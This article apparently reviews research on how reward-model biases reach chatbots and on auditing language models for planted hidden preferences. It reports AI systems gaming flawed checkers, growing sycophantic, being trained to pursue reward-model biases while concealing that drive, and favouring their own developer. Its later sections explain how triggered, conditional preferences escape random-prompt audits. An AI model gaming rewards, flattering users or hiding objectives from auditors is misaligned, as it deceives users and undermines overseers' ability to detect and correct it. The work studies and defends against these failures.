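Real training stops well short of this ideal, and it can reinforce only what the chatbot writes. Skywork's reward model gives extra points for triple spaces in answers about politics, but training can't reinforce triple spaces if the chatbot never types them. Bold type, lists and confident wording appear in ordinary answers, so preferences for them are much more likely to reach the trained model.

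### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced formatting preferences from the training data to the reward model and then to the chatbot. They began with paired tests on released reward models, using 200 pairs per format. ArmoRM scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs but was neutral on lists. FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3 and outputs a single score, preferred the bold version in 95.5% of pairs and the emoji version in only 15%.

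The team then planted such preferences in a reward model. They took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, deleted every pair containing bold type or lists, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the rest. They repeated the training with a few extra pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it.

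| Extra pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each figure comes from a separate reward model, trained with extra pairs for one format only. With 200 test pairs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the first two figures for bold type are indistinguishable, but the later ones are not. For lists, at most about 100 altered pairs were enough to move the reward model from no preference to a clear one.

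Zhang and colleagues first used best-of-N selection to test whether a chatbot would pick up the preferences. They planted preferences for bold type and lists in one reward model and had it choose among 256 answers from a Llama 3 chatbot. The share of chosen answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Selection raised both shares even when the reward model had not been trained on any planted pairs.

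Training had larger effects. The team started with a chatbot that had learned only from example answers and rarely used bold type. They trained it in three ways, each using the reward model with both planted preferences. In the "single pass", the reward model ranked the chatbot's answers to 60,000 prompts once, and the chatbot learned from the best and worst by direct preference optimisation. In "three rounds", the chatbot wrote fresh answers after each 20,000 prompts. The third method was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm.

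| Chatbot | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Single pass | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Another team's chatbot, same starting model, no planted pairs | 41.5% | 48.7% |

The difference came from the fresh answers at each round, since the single pass used the same number of prompts. Once a few bold answers have scored well, the chatbot writes more of them, which gives the reward model more to reward.

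Zhang and colleagues' figure of "less than 1%" describes the reward models with one planted format, but the one used in these training runs had 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. The last row is a bigger problem for the claim that the planted pairs caused the rise, because that chatbot learned from an untampered reward model and uses bold type more than any of the others. The team did not repeat the three rounds with its own untampered reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the planted preference from that of the preference already in ordinary preference data.

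The usual quality check would not have revealed a problem. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers with a rival's, the score rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds. Some of that gain is probably real, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold type in about nine out of ten pairs in the team's tests.

### The same training with an edited reward model

A cleaner test is to train the same chatbot twice, changing only the reward model. In the BIASREDUCER work, Liu and colleagues did this with RM-Mistral-7B, a released reward model that He and colleagues had found to prefer padding. They trained one chatbot with the original reward model and the other with a copy whose final scoring weights they had edited to reduce its reliance on surface features such as length and flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the chatbots' answers.

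| Chatbot | Reward model | Average words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| | original | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| | edited | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| | original | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| | edited | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

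Training with the original reward model made both chatbots' answers longer, more verbose and more sycophantic, while training with the edited one mostly did not. The runs differed only in the reward model's final scoring weights, so the preferences must have reached the chatbots through those weights. The effects were modest, though. The original RM-Mistral-7B had done far worse than chance on pairs where style and human votes disagree, yet the Qwen chatbot trained with it wrote just 57 more words per answer. The sycophancy differences are small, and I would want error margins, which the main results omit, before relying on them.

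### Suppressing one preference can feed another

Developers who find an unwanted preference usually try to cancel it. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested what happens to the chatbot when they do. The team trained a small Llama chatbot with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

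The training was run four times at each of three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, falling from 0.72 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

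The team's explanation is that length and confidence both raise the reward model's score, so a chatbot that can no longer raise its score by writing more learns to sound more confident. Brevity alone may also make answers sound more confident, because a short answer has less room for doubts or reasoning. A run with the length penalty but no reward model would distinguish between the two explanations.

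In the runs without a penalty, 600 steps of training on this reward model left the chatbot's confidence and accuracy where they started, even though Fein and colleagues had found that the model strongly disfavours hedging. The two studies measured confidence differently, and the chatbot was already fairly confident. Still, a preference that looks overwhelming in a paired test produced no visible change until the developers altered a different part of the reward.

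A penalty on length might also encourage sycophancy. The team collected 14,375 answers by eight chatbots to Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the chatbot and the prompt. In the training runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

The paper also proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the problem elsewhere or overshot, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four starting chatbots for one reward model and one repair. The test results are identical for all four, but training improves one chatbot cleanly, improves another while shifting it towards a different bias, and makes the other two worse. The effect of a released reward model therefore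 depends partly on the chatbot someone trains with it, which an inspector may not have.

The team found the same gap in practice when they re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Pooled across all prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But within individual AlpacaEval prompts, the four newer reward models now penalised length, and three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured or penalised it before. The edit by Fein and colleagues held up better and still improved the selected answers for four of the five models. None of the 30 published repairs the team reviewed came with the measurements needed to rule out substitution.

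### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward preference that reached a commercial product. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

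The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

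A playful prompt could account for some of this without training. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

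This is a looser version of a paired test, because the answers differed in more than one word. The answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, which the signal was meant to reward. OpenAI has not published the size of the bonus, the number of datasets, or whether the signal came from a dedicated reward model or a language-model grader. Even if it had published a description of the signal, it could have accurately called it a reward for a playful, nerdy style without mentioning goblins.

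OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions as in samples with them. OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from samples with the instructions to samples without them. That inference is reasonable, though the account reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

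The habit also spread through the data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, so a model can learn to imitate a tic that a reward encouraged earlier. OpenAI searched the example data for GPT-5.5 and found many entries with goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

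GPT-5.5 shows that a model's current reward signals can be misleading. An inspector who examined them after the repair would have found nothing wrong, even though the released chatbot still had the habit. OpenAI does not say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in small models. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B four habits, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), and then measured the habits under the other prompts. They trained the models on example answers rather than rewards, so the study is evidence about how a habit spreads, not how a reward creates it. When they taught the Llama model to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in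 60% of answers under that prompt and in 50% under the others. When they taught the habit under a "playful mentor" prompt, the closest match to Nerdy, it mostly remained limited to that prompt, with rates about 62 percentage points higher than under the others.

That fits OpenAI's usage figures, in which goblins were far more common under Nerdy but not limited to it. Zhao and colleagues also found that after they taught a model one habit with no system prompt, habits it later learned under a specific prompt spread more widely, even when unrelated to the first. Commercial chatbots go through many rounds of training, so a preference tied to one setting may be harder to contain in them than in a fresh laboratory model.

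### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's earlier case involved several reward signals. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, which survives in a forum copy titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

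OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

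This can happen without a change in any signal. Suppose the primary signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 1.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the combined score by 0.30 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the score by 0.10. An inspector who tested only the primary signal would correctly find that it penalises flattery, but would be wrong to conclude that training with the second set of weights discourages it. OpenAI has not published the real signals or their weights.

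OpenAI's own checks did not catch the sycophancy. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. The account is the company's preliminary explanation of its own mistake and includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so the evidence that the update was sycophantic is stronger than the evidence about which signal was responsible.

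### What weakens a preference on its way

The GPT-4o account suggests that a second reward signal can suppress a preference for as long as it has enough weight. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can also suppress a preference, though this has a drawback. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty checker, which gave full marks to any program that came with its own empty test. Although the checker is not a reward model, it has the same kind of flaw, because it gives points for a feature that does not improve the answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the checker in about half of its answers, but with a standard drift penalty of weight 0.05, it never did.

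The penalty also blocked most of the useful learning. Under the system prompt used in training, the share of problems the chatbot solved rose from 38.0% to 45.4% without the penalty and only to 40.7% with it, so a developer who wants large gains has a reason to keep the penalty weak. The team then penalised drift only on answers written without a system prompt, which kept exploitation at 0.2% and accuracy at 44.2%. Accuracy varied by several points from run to run, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the drop in exploitation.

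System prompts can cover up a habit without removing it. In the same experiment, the ordinarily trained chatbot exploited the checker in 53.6% of its answers even when its instructions forbade this. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept every harmful request. A system prompt that told it to refuse lowered the rate from 100% to 26%, compared with 0% for the untrained model. OpenAI also used system prompts in both of its cases. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the Sunday night before the GPT-4o rollback. It also told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins or pigeons, among others, unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI published a command that removes the goblin instruction for users who want the creatures back.

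The effect of later training is harder to predict. In the goblin case it spread the preference, but it could equally dilute a preference that most of the new examples lack. The final Nemotron 3 Ultra chatbot learned from the reward model only indirectly, by imitating a specialist model, so an inspector would have to guess how much of a preference carried over.

### Habits with no matching preference

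It is also unsafe to infer a reward model's preferences from a chatbot's habits. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favour answers that mention "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote answers to 1,000 prompts with and without the word, keeping the content similar. Four outside reward models, including one of Skywork's, preferred the version with "AI" only 13% to 30% of the time. Yet when the researchers used such reward models for best-of-N selection on a chatbot that wrote better answers when it mentioned AI, the mentions increased because the reward models favoured the better answers.

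A company's name could spread in the same way. If a chatbot happened to write its most careful answers when recommending its developer's products, an even-handed reward model would still select for those recommendations. A paired test would correctly find that the reward model has no preference for the company.

The easiest check is best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks its favorite from several chatbot responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends either this or a short training run, with at least two different starting chatbots, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as the suspected feature. Anyone with a released reward model and two open chatbots can run best-of-N selection, but it will not reproduce the other reward signals, reused data or system prompt of a commercial product.

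## Experiments that plant a preference and then look for it

The hidden preferences that researchers have found in released reward models look accidental, since nobody profits from quirks such as a preference for three spaces between words. A reward model built to serve someone's interests would score praise of its developer, the developer's products or a client's positions above equally good answers. Few people would admit to releasing such a model, so researchers test their detection methods by planting a preference themselves and asking other people or programs to find it.

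### What a reward model built to favour its developer would do

Suppose a user asks which online storage service suits a small business. One answer recommends the developer's own service and another recommends a rival's, and both are accurate and well written. An even-handed reward model gives them about the same score. If a slanted one adds half a point for the developer's service, that answer has a 62% chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. A reader would find either ranking defensible, but training can amplify this small gap. With a drift penalty of weight 0.1, the ideal-case formula would raise the share of answers recommending the developer's service from 10% to 94%.

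A client's interest can be harder to spot, because the favoured answers don't have to name the client. A soft-drink maker might want answers about obesity that stress exercise and say little about sugar. The obvious paired test, swapping company names, would miss this preference.

There appears to be no published case of a reward model built this way, and no published experiment in which researchers built one and checked whether inspectors could find the planted preference. We can infer little from this about private reward models, which outsiders can't test.

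*Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes the closest experiment on reward models themselves. The models had a planted trigger, a single meaningless word in the prompt that made them score the worse answer above the better one. A small classifier trained to tell affected pairs of answers from normal ones worked far better on features from a sparse autoencoder than on the network's raw internal numbers, where the difference was almost undetectable. But the classifier learned from examples that already contained the trigger, so the result doesn't show that an inspector would discover an unknown one. The trigger also reversed good and bad answers without favoring any particular company.

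### Language models that favour their own company

The closest natural evidence comes from language models that nobody is known to have deliberately biased. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries on eight widely used models. Most used a word-association task from psychology. The model sees two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good words ("love", "peace") and bad words ("hate", "war"), then writes one of the names after each word. A model with no preference should give each name half of the good words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted 87% to 98% of the words in their own favour.

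When Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference for GPT vanished, with 51% and 53% of words sorted in GPT's favour. The website adds a system prompt telling the model it is ChatGPT, but the API does not, and without that prompt GPT-4o readily agreed that it was Claude 2.0. This let the team vary the model's identity while holding everything else fixed. They added one line telling the model either the truth or that it was a competitor's model, then tested its associations with the companies.

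| Model and comparison | Told its true identity | Told it was the competitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The models favoured the identity they were assigned rather than the company that built them. This held even for an invented model called Kingo and its invented maker. Fame also affected preferences between chief executives. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman even when told it was ChatGPT, though by less than when told it was Gemini.

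Word associations don't necessarily affect decisions, so the team also asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. The models rated a job candidate who praised one chatbot and dismissed another, security software powered by one of them, and the safety of a medical chatbot powered by one of them. The option tied to the model's assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20 of 24 tests. GPT-4o favoured it in all 12 of its tests and Gemini in 8 of 12, with three ties and one result in the opposite direction. The gaps were mostly under a quarter of a point. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the GPT-powered medical chatbot 4.77 and the Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 4.57 and 5.12. The chance that a rating favoured the option tied to the assigned identity was 65.6%, and an instruction to be neutral and unbiased lowered it only to 64.9%.

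Lehr and colleagues conclude that language models have something like self-love, and argue that the models were not merely playing a role. That is debatable, because a model could keep to its assigned role while claiming to be neutral. Whether the models were playing a role makes no difference for graders. If a developer uses its own chatbot as a language-model grader and leaves in the prompt line that tells the model which chatbot it is, the grader may give slightly higher scores to answers that favour the company, without anyone intending it. A test of the same grader without that line could find no preference, as happened with GPT-4o. An inspector therefore needs the full grading prompt as well as the model, and should run the grader under several assigned identities.

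These results come from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old, and from three invented scenarios. It is not known whether dedicated reward models behave the same way. They return a single number and usually aren't told their identity, so this mechanism may not apply to them. But reward models do inherit other values from their base models, so a developer that builds one from its own language model might also pass on a preference for the company.

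### The auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. They planted this drive in a chatbot rather than a reward model, and the 52 reward-model preferences it exploited were fictional. Reward models supposedly liked chocolate in any recipe, for instance, and penalised advice to see a doctor. The researchers rewarded the chatbot for exploiting 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five. They also trained it not to admit any of this.

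Four teams who knew nothing about the planted drive then had about three days to investigate. To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the 52 biases and trace one odd habit to the chatbot's beliefs about reward models. The habit was ending poems with a verse about the poem itself.

| What the team had | Hours until the discovery | Total researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found |
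| Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Found |
| Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Found |
| Conversation with the chatbot only | 14+ | 70+ | Not found |

All three successful teams found invented documents describing the fictional biases, which made up about one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the data they received. The fastest solution took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the network a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which sparse-autoencoder features became active. One of these features was most active on the invented documents. The team without autoencoders wrote the opening words of the chatbot's private notes and let it continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, both good search terms for the data, but the team had already found one of the documents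 through a fictional name that appeared in two places.

The team that could only converse with the chatbot identified fewer than 15% of its planted habits and never found the cause. The team came close, since the chatbot rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each habit separately. The teams with more access also lost time on false leads. Two of them investigated why the chatbot gave the year as 2025, and some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers it kept inserting, a habit that was only one of the 52 biases.

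The game is weaker evidence that an audit with inside access works than people sometimes suggest, because the secret was written out in plain English in the data. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the task unrealistically easy. In a follow-up study, they found that an ordinary semantic search using the fastest team's sentence brought up the same documents. If a company slanted a reward model through its preference pairs, there might be no such document, only a large number of choices that each look reasonable. The hours in the table also can't be used to rank the methods, because the game had only four teams, which differed in size and experience.

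### The open replication

Outsiders could not examine the original chatbot, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a similar one from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and published it with its data in December 2025 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour that researchers use to test their tools, as biologists use fruit flies.

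A language model interrogated this chatbot in 100 conversations and almost never got it to mention reward-model biases, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Two indirect methods had the chatbot write the user's side of a conversation or complete a third-person description of the assistant. These methods had revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, on Anthropic's original chatbot, but they revealed essentially nothing from this one.

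Examining the inside of the network was more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues used a published sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on the planted documents. One of its features became active whenever the chatbot exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, writing needless decimals or recommending a film. The same feature was active on the planted documents. But it also responds to chemistry and technology in the ordinary model, and the researchers, who knew all 52 biases, looked for it in conversations chosen to display them. They did not run an auditing game, and they write that they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that started without knowing the biases.

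### Comparing a suspect with a clean copy

The rules of the auditing game limited comparisons with other data and models, because a real auditor might not have any. Auditing is easier with a clean reference copy, usually the base model, because the auditor can look for what changed rather than search for anything odd in the audited model.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the raw scores that a language model gives every token before turning them into probabilities. For each token w at each position in a text, they calculate

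change(w) = score of w in the suspect − score of w in the base model

The texts are ordinary web pages unrelated to the suspected behaviour. The method lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, 100 of them in the recommended setting, and counts how many lists include each token. Using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts gives 30,000 lists. A chatbot trained on cake recipes might give "cake" a slightly higher score after "The minister said that the". It would still never write the word there, but small increases over 30,000 positions would put "cake" near the top of the count.

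Kocher and colleagues applied this to the open replication and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases among the most frequently raised tokens. Variants of "AI" took the first four places, "Kotlin" (a programming language) came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. "Aluminum", "atomic" and "calcium" also ranked high, which matches the bias towards quoting atomic numbers. Colour words, which belong to a bias about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

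The finders needed only the two models' output scores, not their weights or training data. The figure of one third depends on hindsight, however, because the researchers matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. The token "chocolate" would make most auditors curious, but few would get from "tech" to the planted habit of urging users to follow technological progress, or be able to tell from "Kotlin" which feature of the language was penalised. A token list like this mainly suggests topics for further tests. In other experiments in the same paper, a GPT-5 agent with the token list described what a suspect model had learned better than an agent that could only question the two models, even when ordinary text made up two thirds of the training data.

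In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference closer to commercial favouritism. They gave some small chatbots a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta, and gave separate copies a hidden preference for owls. When asked about favourite sodas, a chatbot with the Fanta preference mentioned Fanta in about half of its answers, but it behaved normally on other subjects. The investigators had access to the altered chatbot's output probabilities and its clean base model, but they didn't have the training data or know what the preference was for.

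Their method adds a very small trainable component to the clean copy and trains it to imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The theory behind it divides the difference between the two models into two parts:

total change = planted preference + everything else

The planted preference pushes the model towards the same few words on every kind of prompt, while the rest of the change varies from prompt to prompt and helps to mask the preference. A small component can't imitate the whole change, so it learns the most consistent part. In the owl chatbot, the eight strongest components of the change contained 86% of the push towards owl words but only 51% of the total change. The imitation therefore mentions owls far more openly than the suspect model does, which makes the auditor's job easier.

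The auditors were programs. Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model questions another, ran 30 separate sessions on each chatbot. AuditBench Investigator, a similar tool, did the same for the Llama chatbots.

| Chatbot and planted preference | Auditor | Found in the suspect | Found in the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| | AuditBench | 13% | 30% |
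| Llama 3.2, Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| | AuditBench | 17% | 67% |
| Qwen3, owls | Petri | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3, Fanta | Petri | 8% | 47% |

Larger components learned the Fanta preference as well as the small one did, but they also learned not to show it on other subjects, and Petri found it in at most 47% of sessions. On Qwen3, Petri missed the preference more than half the time even with the small component.

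A preference planted early might fade when a developer trains the chatbot further. To check this, Talaei and colleagues trained an owl chatbot on school maths problems until its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.5%. It still named owls in 92% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with 94% before. Petri found the preference in the imitation in 28 of 30 sessions, compared with 100% of sessions before the maths training. In the main experiment, Petri had found the owl preference in 70% of sessions. The difference between 70% and 100% is too large to be chance in 30 sessions, so detection seems to vary considerably from one planted chatbot to the next.

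The rates will probably be lower in practice, for two reasons. First, the method suits this kind of planting unusually well, because the researchers trained the chatbot to behave as if it had received a hidden instruction, and the small component works much like an instruction. Talaei and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on preferences introduced through poisoned data or triggers. Second, they told Petri that the chatbot had a planted preference and instructed it to name the preference. Petri's standard questions cover harmful behaviour, including a chatbot's bias towards its own developer, but not a preference for a soft drink.

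### False alarms and damaged test models

An auditor who knows that a preference has been planted tends to report one, even if it is the wrong one. In the open-ended audits by Talaei and colleagues, the most common wrong conclusion was that the chatbot favoured nuclear energy, a preference nobody had planted. Auditors reached it in roughly 25% of sessions on both the owl and the Fanta chatbots, and in about 60% of those sessions it was their only finding.

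At that rate, an auditor who runs many sessions can't flag a model just because one of them reports a preference. If the sessions were independent, five of them would have a 76% chance of producing the nuclear finding at least once, and 30 would almost certainly produce it. The researchers instead counted how many sessions reported the same preference. This works when the true preference turns up in 70% to 100% of sessions. It works poorly on the original suspects, where Petri reported the planted preference in 33% or 37% of sessions, not much more often than nuclear energy. On Qwen3, the planted preferences came up in only 8% and 12% of sessions.

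The nuclear finding might reflect a real leaning in Llama, or a habit of Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked the questions. Running the same audits on the untouched base model would help separate these explanations and measure how often a clean model is wrongly flagged. That rate matters when planted preferences are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 released models had a planted preference, and an audit flagged 93% of those models and 25% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 93 correctly and 2,475 wrongly, so about 96% of its flags would be false.

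Planting a preference can also distort the test by damaging the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 released models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models scored 86% as high as their base model on a test of conversation and far worse on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Planting the same rules with a gentler training method avoided most of the damage.

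The damage affected what the tools found. Among 19 models from another released collection, one tool for reading a network's internal state recovered the planted behaviour better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (correlation 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). Tests on damaged models would therefore underrate that tool. Tests can also overrate a tool, because narrow training can leave obvious traces inside a network that make a planted behaviour too easy to find. According to Wang, Bau and Wallace, the auditing game's reported results cover how often its chatbot showed the planted habits but not whether it had kept its general abilities, so the direction of any error in those results is unknown.

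### What carries over to reward models

Several methods that succeeded on chatbots don't work on a reward model that returns a single number. It can't write a confession or continue a sentence from its private notes, and if asked about its goals, it only scores the question. But NVIDIA's GenRMs and other language-model graders write text, so an auditor can question them. The auditor can also compare their token scores with those of a public base model such as Qwen3, although the differences would also reflect everything else the graders learned about grading.

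A preference planted in a one-number reward model is, however, easier to test for than one planted in a chatbot. The chatbots in the auditing game could hide their drive by declining to talk about it, but a reward model has to score any answer it receives, and a preference that never raised a score would never influence a chatbot. The team that failed in the auditing game spent over 70 researcher-hours in conversation, trying to guess a cause. An inspector with a reward model can write 500 requests for product advice, produce 50 versions of each answer with different company names, and score all 25,000 in 42 minutes, assuming ten answers a second. The same input also gives essentially the same score every time, so another inspector can reproduce the result, whereas Petri's conversations differ each time.

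A clean reference copy is harder to obtain for a reward model than for a chatbot. A chatbot and its base model both generate text, so their outputs are easy to compare, but the base model of a reward model predicts text and gives no scores. The proper reference would be a second reward model trained on the same preference pairs without the planted preference, and only the developer could supply one. Outsiders can use other companies' reward models instead, but the ten that Christian and colleagues compared already disagreed in many ways that nobody is known to have planted.

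Even so, a rough comparison could show whether a reward model favors its own developer. If 50 company names were interchangeable, an unbiased reward model would rank its developer first about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten reward models did so would be 18%, so a single case would be suggestive, and repeated cases on fresh prompts would be strong evidence. Company names are not interchangeable, as the results for chief executives show, so the inspector should check whether the other nine reward models also rank that company highly. The same ranking would rarely reveal a paying client, since some company always comes first.

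Access to data might help less here than it did in the auditing game, because the successful teams there were looking for documents that explained the secret, and preference pairs contain no such explanations. An inspector can still search published preference pairs for a company's name, and a consistent tilt would show up in the counts. The automated search was tested on deliberately injected biases, but these were all familiar formatting habits.

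A better test would be an auditing game for reward models. One group would train several reward models of about 8 billion parameters and plant a preference for an invented company in some of them. Teams with different levels of access would then try to identify which models were biased and what they favoured. The organisers could use the unbiased models to measure how often teams wrongly flag a clean model. They could also check that the biased models rank ordinary answers as accurately as the clean ones, so that teams couldn't identify them by lower overall accuracy.

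## How rare, conditional preferences escape a search

A developer who wanted a reward model to favour its products would have little reason to make the preference apply to every prompt. It could add a trigger, so that answers favouring its products get extra points only when, say, a user asks which accounting software suits a small firm. An inspector can still find such a preference, because a reward model scores any answer, but only by testing the right company under the right condition, which is hard to do.

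### Random prompts

Suppose a preference acts on 1 prompt in 10,000, and an inspector tests the reward model on 5,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary chatbot use. Each prompt has a 0.9999 chance of lacking the trigger, so the chance that all of them lack it is

0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61

The audit misses the preference altogether 61% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general rule. If a trigger appears at random with frequency ε, an inspector who accepts a chance η of missing it needs about ln(1/η)/ε prompts. For a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the inspector needs 2,996 prompts if it appears in 1 prompt in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it appears in 1 in 10,000.

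Scoring two answers to each of 30,000 prompts is feasible, since it takes 100 minutes at ten answers a second. But the inspector would probably see only a few affected pairs, with score gaps that also occur in ordinary pairs. Collecting 400 affected pairs by random sampling would take about 4 million prompts, and the inspector still wouldn't know which pairs were affected.

Srivastava also considers an inspector who chooses each prompt based on earlier answers, and proves that in the worst case this doesn't help. In that case the triggers are scattered at random over all possible prompts, so every prompt is equally likely to be one. The triggers of a commercial preference would cluster by topic, because they have to be questions that matter to somebody's business. If limiting the audit to product questions raises the trigger's frequency to 1 in 100, then 300 prompts give a 95% chance of including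 at least one trigger.

### One suspect

Now suppose the inspector suspects a particular company and runs a paired test on 400 requests for advice, swapping the company's name for a rival's. If the reward model has no preference between the names, each pair is a coin toss, and the standard error of the win rate (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

Over 400 separate questions, a win rate of 60% is four standard errors from 50%. Chance alone produces a result at least that far away, in either direction, about once in 16,000 tests. Four hundred rewordings of one question would be closer to a single observation, so this calculation would not apply.

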